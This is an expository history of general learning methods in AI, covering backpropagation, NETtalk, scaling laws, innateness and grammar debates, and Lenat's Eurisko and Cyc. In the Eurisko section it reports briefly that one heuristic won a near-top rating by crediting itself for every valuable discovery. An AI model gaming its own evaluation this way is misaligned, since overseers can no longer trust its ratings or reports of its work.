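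A network with two hidden units learned through backpropagation to recognize symmetrical strings of six binary digits. It needed 1,208 presentations of each string and found a more elegant solution than any the researchers had thought of. Another network learned to complete short sequences from 20 examples, then correctly completed four out of five new ones. Work on a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs led to a long dispute with linguists. At the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert had given their intuitive judgment that adding layers would be "sterile". The San Diego group concluded that this "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced".

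The evidence justified that conclusion for small problems, and the group did not claim much more. They had no guarantee that the rule would always find a solution, they had not tried it on very complex problems, and their small networks sometimes found solutions that failed on new examples. The grander claim comes from a critic, Papert, who wrote in Daedalus that the appeal of such demonstrations was a vision of larger machines on the same principles that could learn anything learnable, with no inborn tendency to learn one thing over another.

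One of the failures now looks more informative than the successes. The researchers trained a network to add two-digit binary numbers using two hidden units, the minimum for the task. About half the time it got stuck, and gave 4 as the sum of 3 and 3. With one extra hidden unit, it always learned to add correctly. Developers later found that far larger networks are also usually easier to train when they have more units than the task strictly needs.

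The group added some structure by hand to teach a network to tell a T from a C wherever the letter appeared. Each hidden unit took input from a patch of three by three squares, and all the units had to share the same weights, so whatever the network learned in one place applied everywhere. Convolutional networks later used the same kind of weight sharing. The T and C network is therefore evidence for the learning rule, but not for the idea that learning can do without built-in structure.

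Backpropagation was also only one of several methods in the book. Others included Boltzmann machines, harmony theory and competitive learning, which all worked on small problems, but none of these is now the main way to train a leading model. A reader in 1986 who extrapolated from all of these successes would have been wrong about most of them.

The most famous demonstration came the next year, when Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk. It took seven letters at a time as input and output the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a first-grader's speech, it got 95% of the sounds right, and 78% on words from the same child that it had not trained on. A commercial synthesizer turned its output into speech, which sounded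 like babbling early in training and was understandable after about ten passes.

A version with 120 hidden units pronounced 98% of the individual sounds in a thousand common words correctly, but a network with no hidden units, which doesn't need backpropagation, reached 82%. After five passes through a dictionary of 20,012 words, the larger network got 90% of the sounds right. At that rate, if the errors are independent, it pronounces only about half of six-sound words without a mistake.

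Unlike a single success on a toy problem, NETtalk provided some evidence about the effect of size. It improved with more hidden units and a wider window of letters, and the more words it had learned, the better it pronounced new ones. Its error rate fell along a nearly straight line during training when plotted on logarithmic axes. Researchers found the same pattern in language models thirty years later, but the 1987 evidence came from one task and some tens of thousands of words.

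### The objection of 1988

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new chapter on these networks. By Papert's account in Daedalus, they suggested that the new theories "might be built on quicksand", since the evidence came from toy problems. Papert expected trouble at larger sizes mainly because of interference. A network keeps everything it learns in the same weights, so learning one thing may disturb another. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, two tasks together can be arbitrarily many times harder than either alone.

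The symmetry network shows why Minsky and Papert's concern was reasonable. Its weights on each side of the center were in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4. If that pattern continued for a string of 100 digits, the largest weight would be about 560 trillion (2⁴⁹) times the smallest. A bigger network can avoid this by using two hidden units to compare each pair of digits, with weights of ordinary size. But nobody in 1988 knew whether gradient descent would find such solutions to large problems, so Minsky and Papert were right that the evidence was thin.

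A network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned before. Developers partly work around this interference. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already found that the best way to teach NETtalk new words was to alternate them with old ones, and language model developers likewise mix many kinds of text throughout pretraining.

Another argument from 1969 has held up well. Minsky and Papert pointed out that doing everything in parallel can take vastly more computation than a serial procedure, in which each step depends on the result of the last. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some problems that suit a serial procedure in a single pass, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. One of these problems is deciding whether a network of points is connected, which is close to the problem the perceptron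 could not solve. Transformers can solve many more problems if they write out intermediate steps, as current reasoning models do.

### Two slow decades

Backpropagation had some practical successes in the 1990s. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built convolutional networks that read a substantial share of American bank checks, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon played backgammon almost as well as the best human players. In most other fields, though, rival methods did better, and many researchers gave up on networks with many layers.

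One reason was that the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers. In the networks of the time, each unit used an S-shaped curve to squeeze its total input into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of that curve is never more than one-quarter, and backpropagation multiplies the signal by the slope at every layer. Over ten layers, these slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the earliest layers hardly learned. Sepp Hochreiter analyzed the problem in his 1991 thesis.

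The remedies were simple. Around 2010, researchers switched to units like those in the example above, which have a slope of 1 when their total is positive. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed how to choose the initial random weights so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. Suppose a unit adds 1,000 signals of about size 1, each multiplied by a random weight. If the weights are about 0.1 in size, the total is typically about 3, and ten such layers can magnify a signal 100,000 times. With weights of about 0.03, the total stays near 1.

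The other reason was a lack of computing power. The computer that trained NETtalk processed about two letters a second with a network of 10,000 weights. By the late 2000s, researchers could use graphics processors, which were designed for video games and do many multiplications at once. In 2010 Dan Cireșan, Schmidhuber and colleagues used them to train a plain many-layered network with ordinary backpropagation. The network misread only 0.35% of a standard set of handwritten digits, a record at the time. For that task at least, the 1980s learning rule had mainly needed more computing power and more varied examples.

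### Bets on data and depth

Meanwhile, other researchers were finding that more data could matter more than a better method. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested four learning methods on choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Most earlier work had used a million words of text or less, and they used up to a billion. All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and a weak method with a lot of data beat a better one with little. Banko and Brill could use so much text because nobody had to label it. The right answer was the word the writer had chosen, and language models get their training signal the same way.

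In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued more broadly that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. They were right to recommend huge amounts of unlabeled text. But the simple models they had in mind were largely tables that count how often phrases occur, and such tables provide little information about new phrases. Even a trillion words of text contain at most 10¹² of the 10²⁵ five-word sequences that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows. A neural network can treat a new phrase like similar phrases it has seen.

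Bengio and LeCun made the case for deep neural networks in "Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI" (2007). They wanted learners with few built-in assumptions that could handle perception, language and control, and argued that such learners needed many layers, each building on the one below. Their example was parity, the task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. For a string of 100 digits, a deep circuit can do this with 99 simple comparisons, while a popular type of shallow learner needs at least 2⁹⁹ units.

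This shows only that a deep network can represent the answer. Training may not find it, because gradient descent is very bad at learning parity in long strings from examples alone. Bengio and LeCun's forecast held up much better than their example, as deep networks took over speech, vision and language within about a decade. Their own best results in vision came from convolutional networks, which have a good deal of structure built in. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared these with transformers, which assume much less about images. The transformers did worse when trained on 1.3 million images and better when trained on 300 million. Minsky and Papert's opinion about prior structure seems right when data are scarce, but much less so when data are plentiful.

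### ImageNet

The turning point came in a 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had built by paying people online to sort them. Contestants trained their programs on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each new photograph, and it failed if none was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet. It failed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

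AlexNet had 60 million parameters, over 3,000 times as many as NETtalk, and took five or six days to train on two consumer graphics processors. Its creators expected to get better results just by waiting for faster processors and larger datasets. Results did improve, and by 2015 the best networks failed on less than 4% of the images, but this was partly due to new designs, such as the one Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft used to train networks with 152 layers.

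### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data and training compute grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models followed such a law over more than seven orders of magnitude in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by about 11%. To use that increase, they recommended making the model more than five times as large and training it on less than twice as much text.

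Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in 2022. They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first number is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For about the same compute, the formula favored a smaller model and more text, so the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The predicted errors are

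Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

Chinchilla did perform better, including on most benchmarks. The formula also implies quickly diminishing returns, since multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten takes 100 times the compute and removes only about half of the error above 1.69.

The general shape of the curve has proved more reliable than its numbers. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's data and put the remaining error at 1.82. The formula also assumes that all the text is new. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repeating text up to four times is almost as good as adding new text, but further repetition soon stops helping. Changing the training method can shift this limit. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained small models with much stronger safeguards against memorization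 and averaged the predictions of several models. This matched the standard recipe's error with about a fifth as much text.

Lower error in pretraining doesn't always lead to a better product. Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same post-training, the version trained on more text scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks. Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. In a study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025) found that performance rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at a point that depends on the training recipe. They could still predict the results of a large run from its early stages.

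### Error and ability

A scaling law predicts the error on the next token, but the simple-algorithm claim is about what a system can do. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the typical probability of the right token rose from 13.6% to 14.4%. The score on a large set of exam questions rose from 60% to 67.5%, which nobody could have calculated from the 2022 scaling formula. A leading model of 2026 has used perhaps 2,000 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. If that formula still applied, the probability would be about 17%, which doesn't indicate that the newer model can do research mathematics.

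Steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden jump on a whole task. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets 80% of steps right completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that this kind of scoring explains why many abilities seemed to appear suddenly in large models.

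Forecasters can sometimes extrapolate an ability directly. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But this doesn't work for every ability. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) reexamined published data on how benchmark scores change as pretraining error falls, and found a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

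Ability can also rise a long way after pretraining. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on a difficult high school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Better software around a model can help without any further training, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

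## The objection that much of the mind is innate

Scaling laws describe networks that start from random weights, but people don't seem to start that way. In the 1980s, much of the opposition to general learning came from researchers who thought evolution had already supplied a large part of the mind's structure. Innate structure is organisation that exists before learning and comes from evolution in animals or from designers in machines.

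Both sides often merged the claim that machines need innate structure to reach human abilities with the claim that people rely on it. A language model that starts from random weights and becomes fluent is strong evidence against the claim about machines. It is much weaker evidence about people, because a machine can reach the same ability in a different way.

### "There is no trick"

Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the mind as many simple agents, none of them intelligent. An agent called Add puts a block on a tower by calling on Find, Get and Put, which contain no knowledge of towers. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, Minsky asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." Evolution has produced many effective but imperfect methods, and each person develops more. When one fails, the mind can change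 its point of view, fall back on an older method or build a new level of management over the simple ones. *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) opens with a quotation saying that physicists look for the simplest unifying idea, but building a mind means getting very different systems to work together.

*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* adds some evidence for this view, such as behaviors found in every culture, from music to swear words. Nielsen answers that this variety could still have a common cause, just as planets and comets move very differently under one law of gravity. That is possible, but a more direct problem is that Minsky's argument describes the finished mind, and a mind with many parts contradicts the simple-algorithm claim only if learning cannot produce those parts.

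In Daedalus, David Waltz doubted that a randomly connected network could organize itself into a whole mind. He thought the known learning methods were suitable only for producing single modules, and he praised Minsky's book as the best account of the architecture a mind would need. His doubt rested mainly on studies of infants. Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues had found that two-month-olds recognize an object as one coherent thing and are surprised when objects vanish or seem to pass through each other. Babies that young can't have learned this by handling things. Newborn horses and cattle walk and find their mother's milk within minutes.

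In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta ran a version of the infant experiment on neural networks. They trained a network, starting from random weights, to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos by predicting a learned summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. Then they showed it pairs of clips, one of them physically impossible, and checked which clip departed further from its predictions. On one standard set of clips, the network picked out the impossible one 98% of the time. Even versions trained on a week of video beat chance. Networks that predicted raw pixels did much worse, so the design mattered, but nobody had programmed any facts about objects into the network.

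Language models are stronger evidence against Waltz's judgment, since they too start from random weights and learn a far wider range of abilities than he expected of a single module. But the experiments on networks do not refute his evidence from foals, which walk within minutes of birth, before they have had time to learn how.

### Bias and variance

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat gave the case for built-in structure a mathematical form in "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (1992). Suppose researchers train the same method many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. Its predictions for a given case will vary from one sample to the next, and the average squared error has three parts:

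average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average. Noise is the part that no method can predict.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and there is no noise. A rigid method makes strong assumptions, and a flexible one makes few. Trained on four samples each, they predict:

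| Method | Predictions | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Flexible | 5, 8, 12, 15 | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

The flexible method is right on average and still does worse. If ten times as much data cuts its variance to a tenth, its error falls to 1.45, while the rigid method's error can never fall below 9. But when data is scarce, the best method is one whose built-in assumptions happen to be correct, because its bias and variance are both low.

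Geman and his colleagues concluded that a network without such assumptions would need impractically many examples to learn a hard task like vision. They thought the neural networks of the time were largely inadequate for problems like this, and that the fundamental difficulty lay in choosing the right representation, not in learning.

The formula is a theorem, so it still holds, but the amount of data that is practical to use has grown. Google's comparison of convolutional networks with transformers fits the formula, because built-in visual structure stopped being an advantage once there were enough images.

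The common belief that a bigger network must have higher variance also turned out to be wrong. In 2018 Brady Neal and colleagues found that bias and variance could both fall as a network got wider. The following year Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described the typical pattern, in which a growing network's error on new cases may rise until the network is just big enough to fit every training example, and then fall again. This is probably because many settings of a very large network's weights fit the data, and training tends to find one of the simpler ones. Geman and his colleagues were therefore right that a learner needs some bias, but a very general preference for simplicity has achieved much more than they expected.

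### What children don't hear

Noam Chomsky had long made a similar argument about grammar. Children hear a limited sample of sentences and get little correction, yet nearly all learn the grammar of the people around them. Many other grammars would fit the same sample, so Chomsky argued that children must be born favoring some grammars over others. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

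The standard example is how English forms yes-or-no questions. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" A child could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is hungry?" Chomsky thought a person might go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is correct. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had thirty children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, but they never made the error of moving the first "is" in this way.

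Researchers can put a network in the same position by removing every decisive sentence from its training data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) does this for English verbs, which agree with the subject rather than the nearest noun. In the training sentences, the subject and the nearest noun are both singular or both plural, so either rule works. In the test sentences, one is singular and the other is plural. Which rule a model adopts depends on the other sentences in its training data and, with some mixtures, on its random starting weights.

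Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained networks on transcripts of speech to children, in roughly the amount a child hears, and tested them on questions like Chomsky's. The networks predicted the speech well, but the questions they formed fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. A believer in innate grammar would expect this result.

Models trained on much more text routinely form such questions correctly. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) therefore looked at rarer constructions. English speakers accept "Who did John meet and Mary annoy?" but not "Who did John meet and Mary annoy him?" Models up to GPT-3 often assigned a higher probability to the wrong version of sentences like these. They argued that if a model trained on far more language than any child encounters misses the pattern, the child's input is unlikely to be enough on its own.

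That is a fair argument, although GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its failure is little evidence of the limits of current models. The argument's weakness is that the model may have failed because of how it learns, rather than because the data was insufficient. Equally, a model that gets the pattern right after reading trillions of words does not show that thirty million would have been enough.

### Squakt and membled

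The most detailed dispute was about a small part of grammar, the English past tense. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. The network had a single layer of adjustable weights and no rule for adding "-ed". They concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

Two years later, Pinker and Prince examined the network's answers in *On Language and Connectionism*. After about 200 rounds of training on a vocabulary that included 336 regular verbs, it failed on 24 of 72 new ones. It gave no answer for six, including "jump". It turned "squat" into "squakt" and "mail" into "membled".

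Some of the trouble came from representing words as unordered sets of three-sound fragments. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" means straight and "albalbal" means ramrod straight, but both words contain the same fragments, so the network could not tell them apart. The network could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to copy it, although no human language forms words by reversal.

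Pinker and Prince proposed that people memorize the irregular forms and use a rule for the rest. The rule adds "-ed" to any stem, whatever it sounds like. The past tense of "stick" is "stuck", but people say that a hockey player "high-sticked" the goalie because this verb comes from a noun. Speakers do this with almost no examples to learn from.

In *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)*, an open letter posted that September, Pinker and Prince (1988) denied having claimed that networks can't learn the past tense. They wrote that "there may be some nets that can learn it", and that the question was how children learn it. They predicted only that other networks that associated sound patterns in this way would also fail on regular verbs, and pointed out that a three-layer network trained by backpropagation already had.

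Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell tested a network that reads and produces sounds in order in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). They set aside a tenth of their 4,039 verbs for the final test. The network got 98.9% of the new regular verbs right, or 99.7% when it learned other verb forms at the same time. It got only 28.6% of the new irregular verbs right, but its mistakes on these were forms like "throwed", which children also produce. For comparison, Pinker and Prince had estimated that the 1986 network preferred the correct form for about 67% of verbs.

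So a machine can learn the past tense without anyone programming in the rule, but it may not learn it the way people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 copies of the same kind of network from different random weights and compared them with people on invented verbs such as "scride". The correlation with people's choices of regular forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across the copies. Even when they pooled many copies, the fit was worse than that of an older program that learns explicit rules. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports similarly weak correlations for transformers.

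Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, ran the test in Spanish. The verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pong-" in "pongo" (I put) and in all the present subjunctive forms, but "pon-" elsewhere in the present tense. They trained five transformer designs on verbs of this kind and gave them 15 invented verbs that 107 Spanish speakers had already completed. People extended the special stem mainly to the "I" form. The best transformers extended it across the subjunctive but missed the "I" form. Each model had seen only 232 verbs, far fewer than a Spanish speaker knows, so the result is stronger evidence about small networks than about large ones.

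Some evidence comes from GPT-J, a larger model with six billion parameters. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2025) gave it invented adjectives and recorded whether it made nouns from them with "-ity" or "-ness". Where English varies between the two endings, comparison with remembered words explained its choices much better than rules did. The machines' success therefore has not refuted Pinker and Prince's claim about people, although psychologists still disagree about whether people use a rule.

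### John loves the girl

Fodor and Pylyshyn made a broader argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. People who learned a language from a phrase book might not have this ability, since they could memorize any page without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that thought is systematic as well as language, and that this is true of animals as well as people. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the reverse.

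Their explanation is that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, as a speaker builds sentences out of words. Someone who has the parts and the pattern for combining them has both thoughts. A network that only associates one pattern with another might learn the first thought without the second, so its design doesn't explain why people never do. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could carry out the operations of a symbol system, as transistors do in an ordinary computer. But then the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists, who must either leave systematicity unexplained or stop claiming to have an alternative theory.

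No successful network can refute the second half of that dilemma, because a defender can always reply that the network must be implementing symbols. The first half is easier to test. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested it with 20,910 simple commands, such as "walk twice", which a network had to translate into sequences of actions. When they trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best design got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" only on its own, but on other verbs in every kind of combination. The same design got only 0.08% of commands like "jump twice" right. A person who knows what "walk twice" means can easily understand "jump twice", so this result strongly supported Fodor and Pylyshyn.

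Five years later Lake and Baroni largely removed the problem by changing the training. They trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages, each with new meanings for its words, so it had to work out each language from a few examples. On a test with invented words it got 82.4% of the answers right, while 25 people averaged 80.7%. It also made some of the same mistakes as people. It solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly but failed completely when the answers had to be longer than any in its training.

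By then Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had found a way around the length problem with a large language model. In 2022 they gave the model 14 worked examples that broke a long command into shorter ones, and it got at least 99% of the long commands right. People had designed the way the task was broken up, so some of the credit for systematic thinking belongs to them. In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks could also learn to combine familiar parts in new ways just by being made larger and trained on more data, provided the training examples covered the range of tasks well enough.

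The claim that machines need a built-in symbol system has therefore failed. Fodor and Pylyshyn may still be right that systematic thought requires something like symbols, since a trained network may have developed them. If so, a general learning rule was enough to produce them.

### Impossible languages

In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made a broader version of Pinker and Prince's complaint about reversed words. They argued that systems like ChatGPT cannot distinguish languages that humans could learn from those they could not. If so, the systems' success reveals little about the human capacity for language, which makes some grammars easy to learn and others almost impossible.

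Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024. They altered about 100 million words of English in various ways and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. In one version they shuffled the words at random. In another, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came exactly four words after the verb, a kind of counting that no known grammar uses. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions, and did worst on the most thoroughly shuffled ones.

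This refutes the strongest form of Chomsky's claim, but later results were mixed. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in a dozen languages and found that GPT-2 mostly learned the real language more easily than its altered versions, but the results did not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Imry Ziv, Lan, Chemla and Katzir used a wider set of languages and alterations, and in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version just as easily. Random shuffling destroys information that any predictor would use, so a model's difficulty with shuffled text is weak evidence of a humanlike bias. The useful tests keep the altered language as regular as the original, and on these the models look much less human.

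### Millions of words and trillions

Sample efficiency is how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people are far more sample-efficient than machines. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or between 24 and 84 million by the age of twelve. Most developers of leading models no longer publish how much text they train on, but Alibaba disclosed that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, or about 27 trillion words. That is between 300,000 and a million times what a twelve-year-old has heard.

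The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, makes it fairer by limiting training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The organizers reported that the best entries of the first year outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text, but this mostly didn't help.

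The 2024 winner, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words. With 10 million words, it did so about 81% of the time. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. In the division that added images to the text, no entry beat the organizers' baseline.

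These results weaken the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, since a general learner can apparently learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But some of the best early entries went through the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. In 2025 the organizers limited participants to ten passes through the text. The grammar test also covers only part of what a child can do with language, and none of these models can hold a conversation like a twelve-year-old.

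Defenders of innateness have a good reply to the whole comparison. A newborn's brain isn't a network with random weights, because evolution has been adjusting it for hundreds of millions of years. Thomas McCoy and Tom Griffiths (2025) showed how much such a start can help by first training a network on thousands of small artificial languages, which gave its initial weights a preference for the kinds of pattern that languages contain. The network could then learn new patterns from far fewer examples than an ordinary network needs.

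The genome is much too small to hold the contents of trillions of words, but it can encode a preference for one kind of rule over another, which takes little space and can greatly reduce the evidence a learner needs. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and they can ask questions. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head, and it learned to match many common words to pictures.

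Nobody has yet worked out how much of the gap comes from innate preferences, how much from richer experience and how much from a better learning rule in the brain. The answer has mattered little to companies that can train on the internet. It matters more for housework and for learning a particular job, where a machine gets only about as much experience as a person does.

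## The objection that intelligence is mostly knowledge

Douglas Lenat, who led a large AI project in Austin, Texas, and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, also thought that a learner needs a great deal to start with. But they expected people to supply it by hand-coding facts and rules into the system. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they argued that a program does a complex task well mainly because it contains a lot of specific knowledge about the subject. They mocked the hope for something simpler with a list of wishes that included "If only our neural net were big enough."

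The objectors' best evidence was Dendral, a program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. The rules of chemical bonding cut this to 14,715,814, and more chemical knowledge brought it down to about a million. When the programmers added rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, only one structure was left. A much faster computer could have searched all 43 million structures, but chemists already knew how to avoid most of the search.

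By the 1980s companies used thousands of such "expert systems". Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were often enough to make one competent in a narrow field. These systems failed badly outside their fields. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) describes a skin-disease program that a user consulted about a rusty 1969 Chevrolet. The program prompted the user for the color of the spots and diagnosed measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum's remedy was to add the common sense that everyone has but rarely writes down.

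They did not think any important reasoning method was missing. In their view, deduction, induction and analogy were understood well enough, and a strategy for choosing among them was just more knowledge. This is closer to the simple-algorithm claim than it sounds, since both combine a fairly simple program with an enormous store of knowledge and differ over how the knowledge gets into the program.

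### What Lenat learned from Eurisko

Lenat's first well-known program, AM (1976), explored mathematics starting from about 100 simple concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has very few examples, try a more general one". Wolfram (2023) points out in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that a computer can generate true theorems endlessly, so the hard part is telling which ones mathematicians will find interesting. AM rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but then stopped producing good ideas.

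Lenat thought this was because AM could not invent new heuristics, so he built Eurisko, which could. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, against opponents who typically had about 20 large ones. The organizers changed the rules and he won again the next year. Lenat checked Eurisko's work every morning and deleted its bad heuristics, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory. One heuristic got nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable.

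Eurisko stalled too, after several thousand hours of computing in half a dozen fields. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he concluded that the program had too little knowledge, since a learner understands new things by relating them to what it already knows. He and Feigenbaum compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze.

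Lenat and John Seely Brown had offered another explanation in 1984. They traced much of AM's success to Lisp, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. A small change to a short Lisp program often produces another sensible mathematical function, but a small change to a heuristic usually produces nonsense. More facts about the world would not obviously fix that. Gradient descent avoids the problem because it calculates which small changes will reduce the error instead of trying them blindly.

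Later evidence partly supports the idea that knowledge speeds up learning. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a simple new task from a few examples in its prompt, which a network with random weights cannot do. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also drew the learning curve as nearly flat for a program that starts with little knowledge, whereas in pretraining the error falls fastest at the beginning.

### The plan for Cyc

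In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense, at a research consortium of American technology companies. He acknowledged that success was unlikely. The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with his remark that anyone offered a "2-10% chance" of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it.

The first published plan, in *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), was to encode a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything its writers assumed readers already knew. The team began with a short article on coke, the fuel. The article doesn't explain why anyone would use coke to extract metal from ore, because readers know that people run industrial processes to make something more valuable than what they put in. The team would encode 400 very different articles themselves. Then 10 to 50 assistants would copy and edit these to produce the other 30,000 or so, at about a paragraph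 a day each, or 150 person-years in all.

By 1987 the target was just under a million "frames", each a bundle of facts about one concept. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought this was about all that people know, and cited several estimates. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles with 30 concepts each gives 900,000. Marvin Minsky's estimate of four new memories an hour, over the 200,000 hours between birth and age 21, gives 800,000. They expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They thought the program would then learn faster by reading, and would do its own research once it had read what people know.

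Lenat argued that a program can't start by reading, because reading requires common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A program that knows nothing about police or demonstrators can't tell which group is meant, so it can't learn about them from the sentence. Panton and colleagues add that the most basic facts, such as that dead people stay dead, are unlikely to be in any textbook.

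### The three-legged dog

Here are a fact and a rule in a simplified version of Cyc's language:

(isa Rex Dog)

(implies (isa ?X Dog) (legs ?X 4))

The first line means that Rex is a dog. The second means that if anything is a dog, it has four legs. The program puts Rex in place of ?X and concludes that Rex has four legs.

Now suppose Rex loses a leg in an accident. If somebody enters that he has three legs, Cyc contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Cyc's engineers therefore marked most statements as "default true", so other information could override them. When two lines of reasoning conflicted, the program weighed the arguments on each side.

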